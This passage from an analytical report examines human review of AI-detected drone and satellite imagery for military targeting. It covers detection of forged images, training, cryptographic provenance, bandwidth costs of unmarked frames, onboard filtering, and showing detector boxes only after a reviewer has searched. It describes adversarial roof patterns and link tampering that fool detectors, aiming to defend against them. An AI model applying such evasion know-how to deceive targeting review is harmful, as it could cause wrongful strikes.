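| 5 (under 1) | 44% | 61% | 27% | 65% |

The share of altered images that a reader spotted is a poor guide to her skill. Reader 2 spotted many more than reader 1, but she also failed to recognise 35% of the real images as real, compared with 6% for reader 1. If we count every such failure as a false alarm, d′, which measures how well a reader tells altered images from real ones, is about 0.4 for reader 2, 1.0 for reader 1 and 2.1 for reader 4.

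The training made readers 1 and 2 worse at recognising real images. Reader 2 spotted more altered images, but only because she became more suspicious of all of them, and her d′, a measure of how well she could tell altered images from real ones, barely changed. Reader 5 ended up doubting real images more often than altered ones. Only reader 3 clearly gained more on the altered images than she lost on the real ones, though Zhou and colleagues think training shows promise.

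More time did not obviously help either. Readers 2 and 5 spent much longer on the images than the other three and were less accurate. Before training, four of the five readers had slightly more trouble spotting removed cancers, the closest parallel to an erased truck, than inserted ones.

These radiologists judged each image alone, with no earlier mammograms or patient records, and they did not have to make a diagnosis. A reviewer of military imagery might have an earlier picture of the same road to compare. But radiologists know what belongs in a breast, because the anatomy is roughly the same in every patient, while an empty road gives a reviewer no reason to expect a truck. The alterations also date from 2021, and image editing software has improved a great deal since.

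In a newer study, *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) asked 153 people to judge genuine photographs alongside ones that AI had partly edited. Participants were 63.8% accurate for one kind of edit and 56.2% accurate for another. This is somewhat better than guessing, but far too unreliable for deciding whether to trust a single frame.

### Wholly synthetic images

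The best-known study of synthetic images also used medical experts. Tordjman et al. (2026) showed 17 radiologists in six countries 264 X-rays, half of them synthetic. The radiologists first diagnosed 154 of these and rated their technical quality, without knowing that ChatGPT had made 77 of them. When asked afterwards whether anything had seemed unusual, seven of the 17 (41%) said they had noticed AI-generated images.

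The researchers then told the radiologists that some images were synthetic and asked them to sort the real from the fake. They were right 75% of the time on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%, according to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), the press release for the study. They averaged 70% on the remaining 110 X-rays, which involved a different image generator.

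Some outlets, including MedBound Times in *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots*, misreported that radiologists who didn't know about the fakes identified them correctly only 41% of the time. *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026) correctly reports the 41% as the share of radiologists who noticed that there were any fakes. It doesn't show how many of the 77 fakes those seven people could have pointed to. Because the 41% and 75% figures measure different things, the difference between them doesn't show how much a warning helps.

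With only 17 people, the true share who would notice could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%. But ten experts looked through 77 synthetic X-rays without remarking on them, even though half the images they saw were fake. A reviewer who sees one synthetic frame among thousands of genuine ones is much less likely to become suspicious.

The radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both real and synthetic X-rays, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. They could correctly identify a fracture that no patient had. A military reviewer could likewise correctly identify a missile launcher in a synthetic frame, and her report could lead to a strike on an empty field.

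Blum notes that 76% of the radiologists had not known that tools such as ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays, so telling people that such fakes exist might help. Professional experience doesn't seem to help. RSNA reports no link between accuracy and years in the job, which ranged from 0 to 40, although specialists in bones and joints did better than others. In *Evaluation of Perceptual Realism and Clinical Plausibility of AI-Generated Colon Polyp Images*, gastroenterologists judging pictures of the colon were right 61.2% of the time, again with no significant difference by level of training.

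A fake is harder to recognise when its maker started from a genuine image. In *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists judged 1,280 synthetic X-rays and 320 real ones. They recognised 56.1% of the fakes that software had made from a written description alone, but only 34.0% of those it had built on a real X-ray of a healthy person. This matters for military imagery because old satellite pictures of most places are easy to get. The forged "after" picture of the base in Bahrain seems to have been made from one.

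The results also depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult photographs, and 165 people averaged 54% accuracy and improved little over repeated attempts. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), people correctly identified about 85% of both the real and the synthetic portraits. An opponent can make many versions of a fake and send only the best one, so Pavão's harder test is probably closer to what a reviewer would face.

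### Satellite and radar images

Only two of the studies asked people about synthetic overhead images. In Nguyen, Glaser and Biessmann (2024), *Generating Synthetic Satellite Imagery With Deep-Learning Text-to-Image Models*, four untrained people judged 836 small images of scenes like those in aerial surveys of American cities. About a quarter of the images were real, and the rest were synthetic, made by three different methods. They mistook 57% of the images from one method for real, 55% from another and 33% from the third, and called 25% of the real images fake.

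Overall, they were right about 58% of the images. Three quarters of the images were fake, so someone who called every image fake would have scored 75%. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the proportion of fakes.

In the radar study, *HuiYanEarth-SAR*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a generator of synthetic radar images and tested its output on 24 people. Only two were expert interpreters of radar imagery, and they mistook about 35% of the new generator's images for real and about 33% of the real images for synthetic. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fakes approach the limits of what people can distinguish.

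Two experts are too few to establish that. Each set had only 12 images, about three of them real, so if each expert judged one set, the 33% amounts to two mistakes. The images also had a resolution of ten metres, so a truck would be smaller than one pixel. An interpreter has far less to check in them than in a drone frame that shows wheels and shadows.

The table puts these results beside those for X-rays.

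| | Observers | Fakes recognised | Genuine images called fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays made from text (Wang and colleagues) | 4 radiologists | 56% | 8% |
| X-rays built on a real image (Wang and colleagues) | 4 radiologists | 34% | 8% |
| Satellite images (Nguyen and colleagues) | 4 untrained people | 43–67% | 25% |
| Radar images (Liu and colleagues) | 2 expert interpreters | about 65% | about 33% |

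The radiologists caught the smallest share of the fakes built on a real image, but they raised by far the fewest false alarms. No group came close to catching every fake, and the people judging satellite and radar images doubted a quarter or more of the genuine ones.

Software can do better on some of these tasks. In *Deepfake Geography*, Yerzhanuly (2025) trained two kinds of model to recognise synthetic satellite images, and they reached 95% and 87% accuracy. The test fakes came from the same older generators as the training fakes, so both models might do worse on fakes from newer generators. The best general-purpose AI models now beat young adults at spotting synthetic portraits, although people's confidence is still a better guide to their accuracy than the models' confidence is to theirs. The four models that Tordjman's team tested on the ChatGPT X-rays scored between 56% and 85%. An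 army could run such software on each incoming frame, but the reviewer would then depend on a second program to check the first.

### What a warning does

A warning can make a reviewer more careful, but it can also make her doubt genuine imagery. In one session of Zhou and colleagues' experiment, the five radiologists judged 100 images without knowing whether any were fake. All 100 were real, but three of the five radiologists each failed to recognise at least 40% of them as real.

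Seeing altered images seems to have helped. In the next session, which included some, reader 4 recognised 94% of the real images, up from 60%. She may have learned what an altered image looked like and stopped suspecting ordinary ones. A reviewer told only that "the feed may be compromised" is like the radiologists in the earlier session, who had a reason for suspicion but no example of what to look for.

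False alarms matter even more when fakes are rare. In Wang and colleagues' study, radiologists recognised 45% of all the synthetic X-rays and wrongly suspected 7.6% of the real ones. A reviewer with the same rates who saw 100,000 frames, 100 of them fake, would catch 45 fakes and raise about 7,600 false alarms, more than any unit could investigate. That is about 170 false alarms for each fake caught.

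Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their study, where 80% of the images were synthetic. People who know or sense that fakes are common may also call more images fake than they would in ordinary work. When fakes are rare, a reviewer would probably raise fewer false alarms than in this example but miss more of the fakes.

A useful warning therefore has to narrow the search. If headquarters can say that someone may have interfered with one drone's video since noon, the reviewer can concentrate on a few hundred frames that are fairly likely to have been manipulated. If 100 of 1,000 frames were fake, the same rates would give her 45 correct alarms and about 68 false ones, few enough for someone to check.

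### Training intelligence analysts

The study whose participants most resemble military imagery reviewers is *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026), which tested 32 US government intelligence analysts in 2024. Each analyst judged 40 pictures, took a 30-minute lesson from an expert, and judged 40 more. The pictures were ordinary photographs of people and AI-generated equivalents, and the analysts could zoom in and take as long as they liked.

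Before the lesson, the analysts were right 72% of the time, no better than the roughly 75% that members of the public had scored on a larger set of the same kind of pictures. The lesson raised their accuracy by 9 percentage points (95% range 2.7 to 15.4). To rule out that the later pictures were easier, Kamali and colleagues showed half the analysts the two sets in the opposite order.

Most of the gain was on real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. On AI-generated pictures, it rose by about 4 points, which could be chance. This is surprising, because the lesson showed 50 AI-generated pictures and only seven real ones. In several earlier studies that Kamali and colleagues review, training helped people spot fakes but made them more suspicious of real images. In one of those studies, recognition of synthetic faces improved by nearly 20 points, while recognition of real faces fell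 by 5.

The seven real pictures may explain the difference. They had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks and uneven focus, and the expert used them to show that a flaw doesn't prove a picture is fake. Reviewers of drone video need the same lesson, since much of what they see has lost detail when sent over a weak link. But this explanation is a guess, because Kamali and colleagues did not test the lesson without those pictures.

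The benefit may not extend to aerial imagery without faces, such as an image of a farm road. The lesson taught analysts to look for waxy skin and similar signs, which are easiest to see when a face fills the frame. Accuracy on portraits rose by about 40 points, while the changes for full-body pictures and both kinds of group picture were too uncertain to count as gains or losses.

The share of analysts' written comments that mentioned errors of physics, such as wrong shadows, reflections or perspective, fell from 20% before the lesson to 7% after it. This is another reason for caution, because these errors are among the few signs that would also appear in a forged aerial picture. Kamali and colleagues treat the comments as exploratory, partly because an AI model classified them, and there were fewer comments after the lesson than before. Still, a course for imagery reviewers would need its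 own examples, such as tracks that stop for no reason and buildings whose shadows point the wrong way.

The second test also came immediately after the lesson, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts. The lesson covered flaws typical of generators at the time, so reviewers would need new examples as generators improved, much as detectors need retraining.

### Earlier images and other sensors

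People spot fakes much better when they can compare them with a genuine image. When a radiologist had missed a synthetic X-ray built on a real image, Wang and colleagues showed it to them again beside a real X-ray of the same condition. The radiologists then picked out the fake in 79% of the pairs for one generator and 84% for the other.

Some of those answers were lucky guesses, since there were only two images to choose from. If a radiologist truly recognised a share k of the fakes and guessed at the rest, the share of correct answers would be

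k + (1 − k)/2.

Setting this equal to 79% and 84% gives k of about 58% and 69%. So with the comparison image, the radiologists could recognise well over half of the fakes they had missed. However, they knew that one image in each pair was fake, which a reviewer wouldn't know.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals rarely have a suitable image at hand. Military reviewers may be better off, because satellites and drones photograph the same places repeatedly. An earlier picture of the farm road could show that a barn has moved or a ditch has disappeared. It is less useful for detecting an erased truck, since trucks come and go. A forger who has the same earlier picture can also keep the barn and the ditch where they were.

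Reviewers are harder to fool when they have images from a second sensor, because the opponent would have to make both images agree. If someone has erased a truck from a drone's video, a radar image taken at the same moment may still show the truck. An infrared camera may also help expose an inflatable tank, which can look convincing in visible light but has no hot engine.

Sometimes people have to inspect the place an image shows to tell whether the image is real. Kamali and colleagues describe a case from December 2025, when a minor earthquake struck England and someone posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains until an inspection settled whether the damage was real, and 32 services ran late. Troops can rarely inspect a target in person, but they can send another drone.

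### Proof of origin

The other approach is to record where an image came from, so that nobody has to judge it by eye. Tordjman's team recommends invisible watermarks and a cryptographic signature that the equipment attaches when it takes the image. Wang and colleagues want digital signatures and logs of every transfer.

To sign an image, the camera reduces the image data to a short number, called a hash, and uses a secret key to compute a signature from it. The receiving computer calculates the hash again and checks it against the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has changed even one pixel since the image was signed, the check fails. Unlike a radiologist's or an analyst's judgment, the check doesn't become less reliable as fakes become more realistic.

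A signature check also fails when the change is innocent. Compressing a video or cropping an image alters the data, so each computer that does this has to check the old signature and add its own. If one doesn't, the reviewer receives an image without a valid signature and can't tell whether someone forged it or a technician forgot to update the software. During a switch to new equipment, most unsigned images would probably be genuine.

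An image with a valid signature can still mislead. An intruder who has stolen the key can sign a forgery. Genuine footage from last week will pass the check today unless the signature also covers the time of recording. The camera will also sign a picture of an inflatable tank or a patterned roof, because the picture accurately records what was in front of the lens.

The right remedy therefore depends on what the opponent has manipulated.

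| Manipulation | What a reviewer can see in the unmarked frame | What else would help |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern on a vehicle | The vehicle, and often the pattern | Comparing her count with the detector's; software that finds known patterns |
| Faint change to the digital image | The vehicle, but probably not the change | Comparing her count with the detector's; a signature |
| Object erased or inserted | The false content, sometimes with visible flaws | A specific warning; training with aerial examples; earlier images; a second sensor; a signature |
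| Wholly synthetic frame | A plausible scene, sometimes with visible flaws | The same measures as for an erased or inserted object |
| Old footage in place of live video | A genuine scene from the wrong time | A signed time of recording; a second sensor |
| Decoy | A convincing object, perhaps with the wrong shadow | A second sensor; a signature would not help |

An army that mainly fears roofs patterned to fool detection software has good reason to show reviewers the unmarked frame. If it fears an intruder altering video in the link, removing the boxes won't make the frame any less false, and signing imagery at the sensor would help more than any change to the display.

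## What access to unmarked imagery costs in bandwidth and time

At the tactical edge, where forward units and vehicles have little computing power and weak or interrupted communications, the link may be too slow to deliver an unmarked frame to the reviewer. If the frame does arrive, she needs time to search it, and a faster link does not shorten that time.

### One camera on a one-megabit link

An uncompressed colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, with 8 bits for each of three colours, takes up

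1,920 × 1,080 × 24 ≈ 49.8 million bits,

or about 50 megabits. At 30 frames a second, that makes about 1.5 gigabits a second, the figure that Canel, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Video Analytics on Constrained Edge Nodes*, also give.

Drones therefore compress their video before sending it. Canel and colleagues put a low-quality compressed stream of this size at about 2 megabits a second. Wang, Feng and colleagues measured 10 megabits a second for high-definition drone video in their 2018 paper, *Bandwidth-efficient Live Video Analytics for Drones via Edge Computing*. In a 2008 test flight, a US military data link carried drone video and its accompanying data at 10.71 megabits a second, according to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government.

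A list of detections needs far less bandwidth than video. If a detector reports 20 objects once a second and each report is 50 bytes, the list takes 8 kilobits a second, less than 0.1% of a 10-megabit video stream. When the detections are sent as data alongside full-frame video, hiding the boxes uses no extra bandwidth. If the boxes are burned into the video, showing unmarked imagery means sending a second copy, which roughly doubles the load.

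Some links are too slow to carry video. *DynaFilter* (Zhang, Liu and Mottola, 2026) describes satellites whose connections often provide only kilobits a second, and sometimes nothing. The table shows how long different items take to send at 1 megabit a second and at 10 kilobits a second.

| Item | Size | At 1 megabit a second | At 10 kilobits a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed frame | 50 megabits | 50 s | 83 min |
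| Frame compressed 10:1 | 5 megabits | 5 s | 8 min |
| Frame compressed 100:1 | 0.5 megabits | 0.5 s | 50 s |
| Image chip of 10 kilobytes | 0.08 megabits | 0.08 s | 8 s |
| 20 detections | 0.008 megabits | 0.008 s | 0.8 s |

An unmarked frame can be compressed, so sending one doesn't have to take 50 seconds. The Range Commanders Council, which represents US military test ranges, reports in *Image Compression* (2023) that the average person often can't tell a picture compressed 10:1 from the original, and that streaming video very commonly uses ratios above 100:1. At 100:1, a whole frame takes about half a second to send, about as long as six chips at 0.08 seconds each.

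A reviewer on the 1-megabit link could therefore receive one good frame of each target within seconds, but not continuous video from even one camera. On the 10-kilobit link, she would wait eight minutes for the same frame, and image chips may be all she can get before a decision is due.

### Filtering on board

Several drones usually have to share the available capacity. Wang and colleagues calculated that 50 drones sending high-definition video would use all of a rural 4G cell's theoretical capacity of 500 megabits a second. In combat the cell towers may be gone, and the balloons that provided emergency coverage in Puerto Rico after a hurricane could carry only about 10 megabits a second per cell, enough for one drone.

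Wang and colleagues put a small, fast classifier on the drone. It estimated how likely each half of a frame was to contain something of interest, and the drone sent only the halves that scored above a threshold. A slower, more accurate detector on the ground would then locate the object, so the classifier did not have to. The team tested the classifier on recorded aerial video, counting an event as caught if at least one frame of it got through.

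| Search for | Events caught | Average data rate, unfiltered | Average data rate, filtered | Average delay before the first frame sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62 of 62 | 10.7 Mb/s | 5.1 Mb/s | 0.1 s |
| Moving cars | 8 of 11 | 7.0 Mb/s | 0.03 Mb/s | 4.9 s |
| A raft in a flood | 28 of 31 | 7.0 Mb/s | 0.24 Mb/s | 12.7 s |
| Elephants | 25 of 25 | 7.0 Mb/s | 0.43 Mb/s | 0.3 s |

The search for cars most resembles the farm road. The filter cut the data by a factor of about 200, but it failed to send three of the 11 events to the ground. A lower threshold would have caught them all, but it would also have sent more empty frames. The average delays leave out the missed events, which in effect have an infinite delay.

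Canel and colleagues found a similar trade-off with fixed street cameras. They installed small classifiers beside a camera to detect pedestrians wearing or carrying something red, and sent only the matching stretches of video. One classifier used 6.3 times less bandwidth than heavily compressing and sending the whole stream, and another used 13 times less. The second saved more because it dropped more frames, including some that showed the people it was meant to detect. Higher bandwidth savings can therefore reflect more missed targets rather than a better filter.

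Both studies are several years old and neither was military. Small computers now run much better detectors, which should miss less at the same data rate. But the trade-off remains, because these systems still save bandwidth by leaving out some of the imagery.

### Drones and satellites in 2026

Early filters on satellites were crude. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (2026) gives the example of Phi-Sat-1, which discarded cloudy images in orbit, and notes a move towards running models that can describe an image in words. A reviewer loses little when a cloudy image is discarded, because she could not have seen the ground anyway, but a filter that looks for particular objects discards images she could have used.

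In September 2026, China launched several radar satellites with onboard processing. At least one can form a radar image and detect and recognise targets without help from the ground, according to a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The commentary gives no error rates.

Other projects are at an earlier stage. The YAM-9 satellite has used a small Google model to identify features in its own images, but only for two live captures as of July, Nield (2026) reports in *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing*. In tests on the ground, the system had 88.2% accuracy in sorting 7,960 images into broad categories, such as beach or residential area, which is a much easier task than finding a truck. In December, the radar satellite company Synspective and two partners signed a letter of intent to build a demonstrator, with the aim of delivering intelligence faster,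 according to Faleti (2026) in *Synspective, Ubotica and Phantom Space Plan Orbital AI Demonstration for SAR Intelligence*.

*Real-Time Edge Intelligence in UAV for Search-and-Rescue* (Vincent, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype for drones built around a cheap hobby computer. Its software first dropped frames whose overall mix of colours had barely changed, which reduced a clip of 4,024 frames to 19. It then ran a detector on those 19 and kept only the frames in which the detector found a person.

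The filtered output was 32.7 megabytes, about a seventh the size of the original 240-megabyte clip. Vincent and colleagues compare it instead with the 906 megabytes produced by running a detector on every frame and rebuilding the video. They simulated the transmission by copying files to a folder, and they estimated that it would take 0.33 seconds at 100 megabits a second because they confused megabytes with megabits. The correct figure is about 2.6 seconds, and on a link of 1 megabit a second the file would take more than four minutes. The filtering took 12.6 minutes.

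Zhang and colleagues' system is more selective. Someone on the ground requests a type of object, and the satellite searches the compressed data for matching texture and movement, then sends only the parts that seem relevant. In tests with public satellite and drone imagery, this saved 92% of the bandwidth for video. In over 90% of the frames they analysed, the objects of interest filled only 12% to 17% of the picture. An operator with a slow link has good reason to leave out the rest, but any truck the system failed to mark would be in the part left out.

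Faster links could weaken the case for filtering. Huxiu reports a laser link between a satellite and the ground that reached 120 gigabits a second, enough for about 80 uncompressed high-definition streams. But the beam is narrow and cloud interferes with it. The imagery would still have to travel from the ground station to the forward unit, probably over a much slower link.

None of these accounts describes a military drone in service. There appears to be no public figure for how much military imagery onboard software filters out before anyone sees it.

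### What removing the boxes cannot restore

If the drone over the farm road sends only chips, a reviewer who hides the boxes on her screen will see three small pictures of trucks but not the road behind them. According to ImpleoTV's *MISB 0903 Converter Library Version 2.0.7*, the format for detection data also allows a system to send detections without any imagery, in which case hiding the boxes would leave her with no picture.

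A filter that sends whole frames is safer in one respect, because a frame with three detected trucks brings the fourth along. The drone drops the frame only if the detector misses every truck in it. If the detector misses each truck with probability q, independently of the others, it drops a frame containing n trucks with probability

qⁿ.

With four trucks and a q of 0.1, the detector would miss all four in one frame in 10,000. If the opponent puts patterns on all four and raises q to 0.9, it would miss them all in about 66% of frames. Reviewers would not see a single launcher with such a pattern in 90% of the frames that captured it, whichever method the drone used. Whole-frame filtering therefore protects well against occasional misses in a convoy but poorly against a well-disguised vehicle on its own. The misses would probably not be independent, since one pattern could fool the detector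 on every roof at once.

The reviewer also loses clues that something is wrong, such as a picture too dark for the detector to work in. With onboard filtering, she receives nothing whether the road is empty, the detector has failed or all the trucks carry patterns that hide them from the detector, and a broken link may look the same to her.

A check on the filter can miss the same things the filter missed. To confirm that their summary had left out nobody important, Vincent and colleagues tracked every person the software had detected in the full clip and looked for the same people in the 19 frames. This check could reveal people lost when the software dropped similar frames, but not people the detector had never found.

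A printed pattern that hides a truck from an ordinary detector might make the truck stand out to a filter that looks for unusual parts of an image. *Online Data Thinning via Multi-Subspace Tracking* (Jiang and Willett, 2016) proposed such a filter for aerial images. It learns what the usual trees, grass and road look like, then sends the patches that differ most from their surroundings instead of patches that match a known class. Jiang and Willett did not test it against printed patterns, and an opponent could presumably design a pattern to look like grass.

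### The reviewer's copy and the detector's input

Earlier, the detector and the reviewer worked from the same picture. But a detector on a drone can examine the picture before the drone compresses it for transmission, so the reviewer's unmarked frame may contain less detail than the detector's.

The loss of image quality can be large. McGuinness, Balster and Priddy (2015), in *Beyond H.264*, note that drones often have to compress their video heavily, send fewer frames or reduce the resolution to transmit it. Wang and colleagues compressed a test video to different sizes and found blurring and distorted motion already at 1,833 megabytes. At 147 megabytes, their best detector performed about as well as a weaker one did on good images.

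Canel and colleagues found that running their two classifiers beside the camera, where the original video was available, gave accuracy scores 1.5 and 1.9 times as high as running them on a full stream compressed to a similar data rate. They attribute the difference to fine detail destroyed by compression. These results are for software, and people may cope better or worse with the same loss.

Compression also degrades some parts of a landscape more than others. The Range Commanders Council's *Digital Motion Imagery Compression Best Practices Guide* (2012) explains that grass, bushes and trees need more data than plain sky to keep the same quality. On a link with a fixed data rate, a truck parked against a hedge may therefore look worse than one on bare concrete. Jiang and Willett add that standard compression is designed for good quality over the whole picture, regardless of what an analyst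 needs to see in it.

This mismatch affects each kind of manipulation differently:

- A printed pattern may be sharp enough in the original to fool the detector but reach the reviewer as a smudge. She can still count the truck if it is large enough, but she has less chance of noticing why the detector missed it.
- A faint change to the digital image may disappear altogether. If someone then runs the same detector on the reviewer's copy, it may find the truck that it missed on board. That would be a useful warning, except that compression also changes a detector's results when nobody has interfered.
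- If someone has pasted an object into the image, compression may blur the edges that would have given the forgery away. It also adds blocks and smears of its own, which a suspicious reviewer may mistake for tampering.

A mismatch between the video and the detector's data can reveal tampering that happens after the detector has run. If an intruder in the radio link erases a truck from the video, the data may still put a box where the truck was, because the onboard detector processed the original video, unless the intruder changes the data too.

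Someone looking for traces of a forgery might ask for sensor-level data instead. Because each point on the sensor records only one colour, this data isn't necessarily larger than an uncompressed picture. A frame of the same dimensions would take up about 25 megabits at 12 bits a point, and about 50 at 24 bits. The usual heavy compression would defeat the purpose, and lossless compression typically reduces general imagery only to between a half and a third of its original size, according to the Range Commanders Council. The frame would therefore take roughly 8 to 25 seconds to send on the 1-megabit link. That delay is acceptable for one disputed image, provided a trained specialist with the right software is there to read it.

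### How much longer the search takes

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how much longer a reviewer takes to review an unmarked military frame than an annotated one. Wang and colleagues divide the delay between a drone's camera and a human response into four parts, but they leave out human reaction time, which they assume is the same for every filtering method.

Results from other fields differ. A reliable arrow roughly halved search times in the headset experiment with toy bricks, while AI made no clear difference to reading times in the Dutch mammography study. The headset task ended when people found one target, but the radiologists had to judge the whole case. A reviewer who must count every vehicle in a frame is more like the radiologists, so removing the boxes might add less time than the headset result suggests.

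Without a measured figure, it is still possible to calculate what different delays would cost. An extra e seconds on each of n images takes

ne/3,600

hours of someone's time. Katrina Manson's figure for the Maven Smart System was 5,000 targets a day. An extra five seconds on each would take about seven hours in total, or roughly one more person's shift. An extra 30 seconds would take about 42 hours, or five to six people. An army that can afford to strike 5,000 targets a day can probably afford that, at least if the imagery is already on the reviewers' screens.

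Requiring someone to search every continuous video feed takes far more time than requiring an unmarked look before each strike, although both give reviewers access to unmarked imagery. One feed running day and night produces 168 hours of video a week, so watching all of it would occupy more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for breaks. Annotations save most of this time by letting people skip the video, as supporters of the machine's first pass argue.

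### Fetching the recording later

A drone can store the video it doesn't send. Wang and colleagues measured 4.7 gigabytes for an hour of high-definition video, so a 16-gigabyte memory chip holds more than three hours. In their design, the drone keeps all its video, and people or software on the ground can request the parts it didn't send.

The test video contained five instances of someone pushing or pulling a suitcase, an action hard to recognise from a few scattered frames. When a person and a suitcase-like object appeared together in the frames that had arrived, the ground computer requested the frames in between. It made seven requests, two of them unnecessary, and found many more of the actions for a small increase in data. But if the drone's filter was very strict, too few frames arrived to trigger a request.

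The same problem would arise on the farm road, where three chips give the reviewer no particular reason to ask what was behind the third truck. Like the analyst in Talbert's hotel exercise, she would need either a second source of information or a rule requiring her to look anyway.

Retrieval is also slow. At 4.7 gigabytes an hour, one minute of video is about 630 megabits and takes more than ten minutes to cross the 1-megabit link. A full hour would take more than ten hours. Requesting a single frame is much quicker. ImpleoTV's *Supported MISB 903 (VMTI) tags* lists a field in the detection format that links a detection to a stored image, but an object with no detection has no such link.

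Uncompressed recordings can take hours to download even over a good link. In the Range Commanders Council's example of a typical mission, one tracking station with four cameras records about 500 gigabytes in up to four minutes. Downloading this at 200 megabits a second takes 5.6 hours, or 33 minutes if it is first compressed 10:1. These cameras film missile tests, some at 1,000 frames a second, so an ordinary drone produces far less data.

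For very wide aerial views, the recording on the drone may be the only complete copy. Jiang and Willett cite a sensor reported to collect video with about a billion pixels per frame, equivalent to nearly 500 high-definition frames. They wrote in 2016 that analysts mainly used such recordings after an event, to work out what had led to it. Reviewing the recording afterward can expose a manipulation too late to affect the decision, but still in time to warn other units about the pattern. If the opponent shoots the drone down first, the recording is lost too.

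### Delay while the target moves

A truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers ten metres a second. On the 1-megabit link, it moves 50 metres while a frame compressed 10:1 arrives, and 500 metres while an uncompressed frame arrives. By the time the reviewer has received a one-minute clip, the truck has gone more than six kilometres. If it can leave the road in any direction, the area it might be in grows with the square of the delay, so a delay ten times as long makes the search area a hundred times as large.

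Annotations can reduce this problem. At 8 kilobits a second, detections use less than 1% of the 1-megabit link, so they can keep arriving while the frame downloads. The reviewer can examine a picture that is a few seconds old while a track shows where the truck is now. This works only for trucks the detector can follow, which excludes the fourth truck.

Interruptions matter more than speed on some links. Suppose a 1-megabit connection works for ten minutes in every 90. In that time it can carry 12 uncompressed frames, 120 frames compressed 10:1 or 7,500 chips. If a chip makes the reviewer suspicious just as the connection drops, she waits 80 minutes for the full frame, and the truck could be 48 kilometres away by then. For a moving target, the drone has to send the wider view with the chip, before anyone knows whether it will be needed.

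A drone that transmits for 50 seconds may also be easier for an opponent to locate than one that transmits for a fraction of a second. Wang and colleagues mention that stealth may be the crucial requirement of a military mission.

Buildings don't move, so a reviewer checking a planned target a day or two before a strike could wait for a good unmarked frame to arrive over a very poor link. At 10 kilobits a second, even an uncompressed frame would arrive in under an hour and a half.

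## Looking first and seeing the annotations second

A reviewer who has received the full frame can see it both without boxes and with them. On a third view of the problem, the order is what matters. If she searches the plain frame first, the boxes can't steer her search, and she can still use them afterwards to find what she missed.

On the farm road, the look-first order would go like this:

1. The screen shows the frame without annotations, and the reviewer searches it.
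2. She clicks on every vehicle she finds and submits her answer, which she can't change later.
3. The boxes appear, and software points out where they differ from her clicks.
4. She explains each difference. Beside the fourth truck she might write "no box, printed pattern on roof". If a box shows her a truck that she had overlooked beside a hedge, she adds it to the count.

If she and the detector both miss a truck, there is no difference to explain, and the truck stays missed.

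The invented numbers from the earlier worked example show why this might beat either display alone. With no boxes to distract her, she misses 30% of the trucks that the detector missed. Once the boxes appear, she misses only 2% of the trucks that it marked. If the detector misses a share q of the trucks, her overall miss rate is

0.30q + 0.02(1 − q) = 0.02 + 0.28q.

| | Detector misses 10% | Detector misses 90% |
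|---|---|---|
| Boxes from the start | 7.8% | 54.2% |
| Unmarked frame only | 30% | 30% |
| Look-first order, at its best | 4.8% | 27.2% |

This assumes that she searches the plain frame as carefully as she would if no boxes were coming, and that she accepts a correct box as readily as if it had been there from the start. Experiments cast some doubt on both assumptions.

### Marks at once, on request or afterwards

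*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports the most direct comparison. In each of two experiments, 20 people from the University of Warwick, mostly about 19 years old and with no medical training, looked for cancers in mammograms. They saw 1,000 images in each condition, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had pasted in.

A red box imitated the output of detection software. Of the 100 images with a cancer, 60 had the box on the cancer, 20 had it on healthy tissue, and 20 had no box. A quarter of the 900 healthy images also had a box. Participants had been told that the boxes could be wrong.

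In the first experiment, each person did one session in which the boxes appeared with the image and another in which they answered without a box and then chose whether to request one. In the second experiment, people always saw the software's result after answering, and then answered again.

| | Experiment 1: at once | Experiment 1: on request | Experiment 2: at once | Experiment 2: after a first search |
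|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 26% | 32% | 29% | 21% |
| Cancers missed when the box was on them | – | – | 6% | 11% |
| False alarms | 30% | 17% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Showing the boxes after a first search led to the fewest misses, with no clear increase in false alarms. The comparison with boxes on request is weaker than the comparison with boxes from the start, because it is between different groups of people, and Kunar had encouraged the second group to take their time.

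The improvement came mainly from images with the box in the wrong place. These are the closest match to the farm road, where other objects have boxes and the fourth truck doesn't. When a cancer was present but the image had no box, the order made no clear difference. The experiment therefore gives less support for looking first when the detector has missed everything in a frame.

The experiment could also count a missed cancer as a success, because people said only whether a cancer was present, not where it was. If someone overlooked the real cancer, then saw a red box on healthy tissue and changed her answer to "present", she scored a hit. Kunar thinks something like this happened, because second answers took about half a second, against 1.3 seconds for first answers. That is too quick for a thorough new search, so people probably trusted that the software had found something they had missed.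 Similarly, a reviewer who has found three of four trucks might add a shed that the software wrongly marked as a truck, and still not see the fourth truck. She should therefore click on each vehicle instead of only entering a number.

Sensitivity (d′) was also about the same in both orders. People had become more willing to say "cancer", which should have led to more false alarms but apparently didn't, a result Kunar calls puzzling.

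The 5-point rise in misses under correct boxes is a problem for the look-first order, since a good detector's boxes are usually correct. If the reviewer in the worked example missed 7% of marked trucks instead of 2%, she would miss 9.3% of all trucks on an ordinary day and 27.7% on a day when the detector missed 90% of them. Compared with seeing boxes from the start, she would miss slightly more trucks on the ordinary day and about half as many on the day of the attack. The two orders would have equal miss rates when the detector missed about 14% of trucks.

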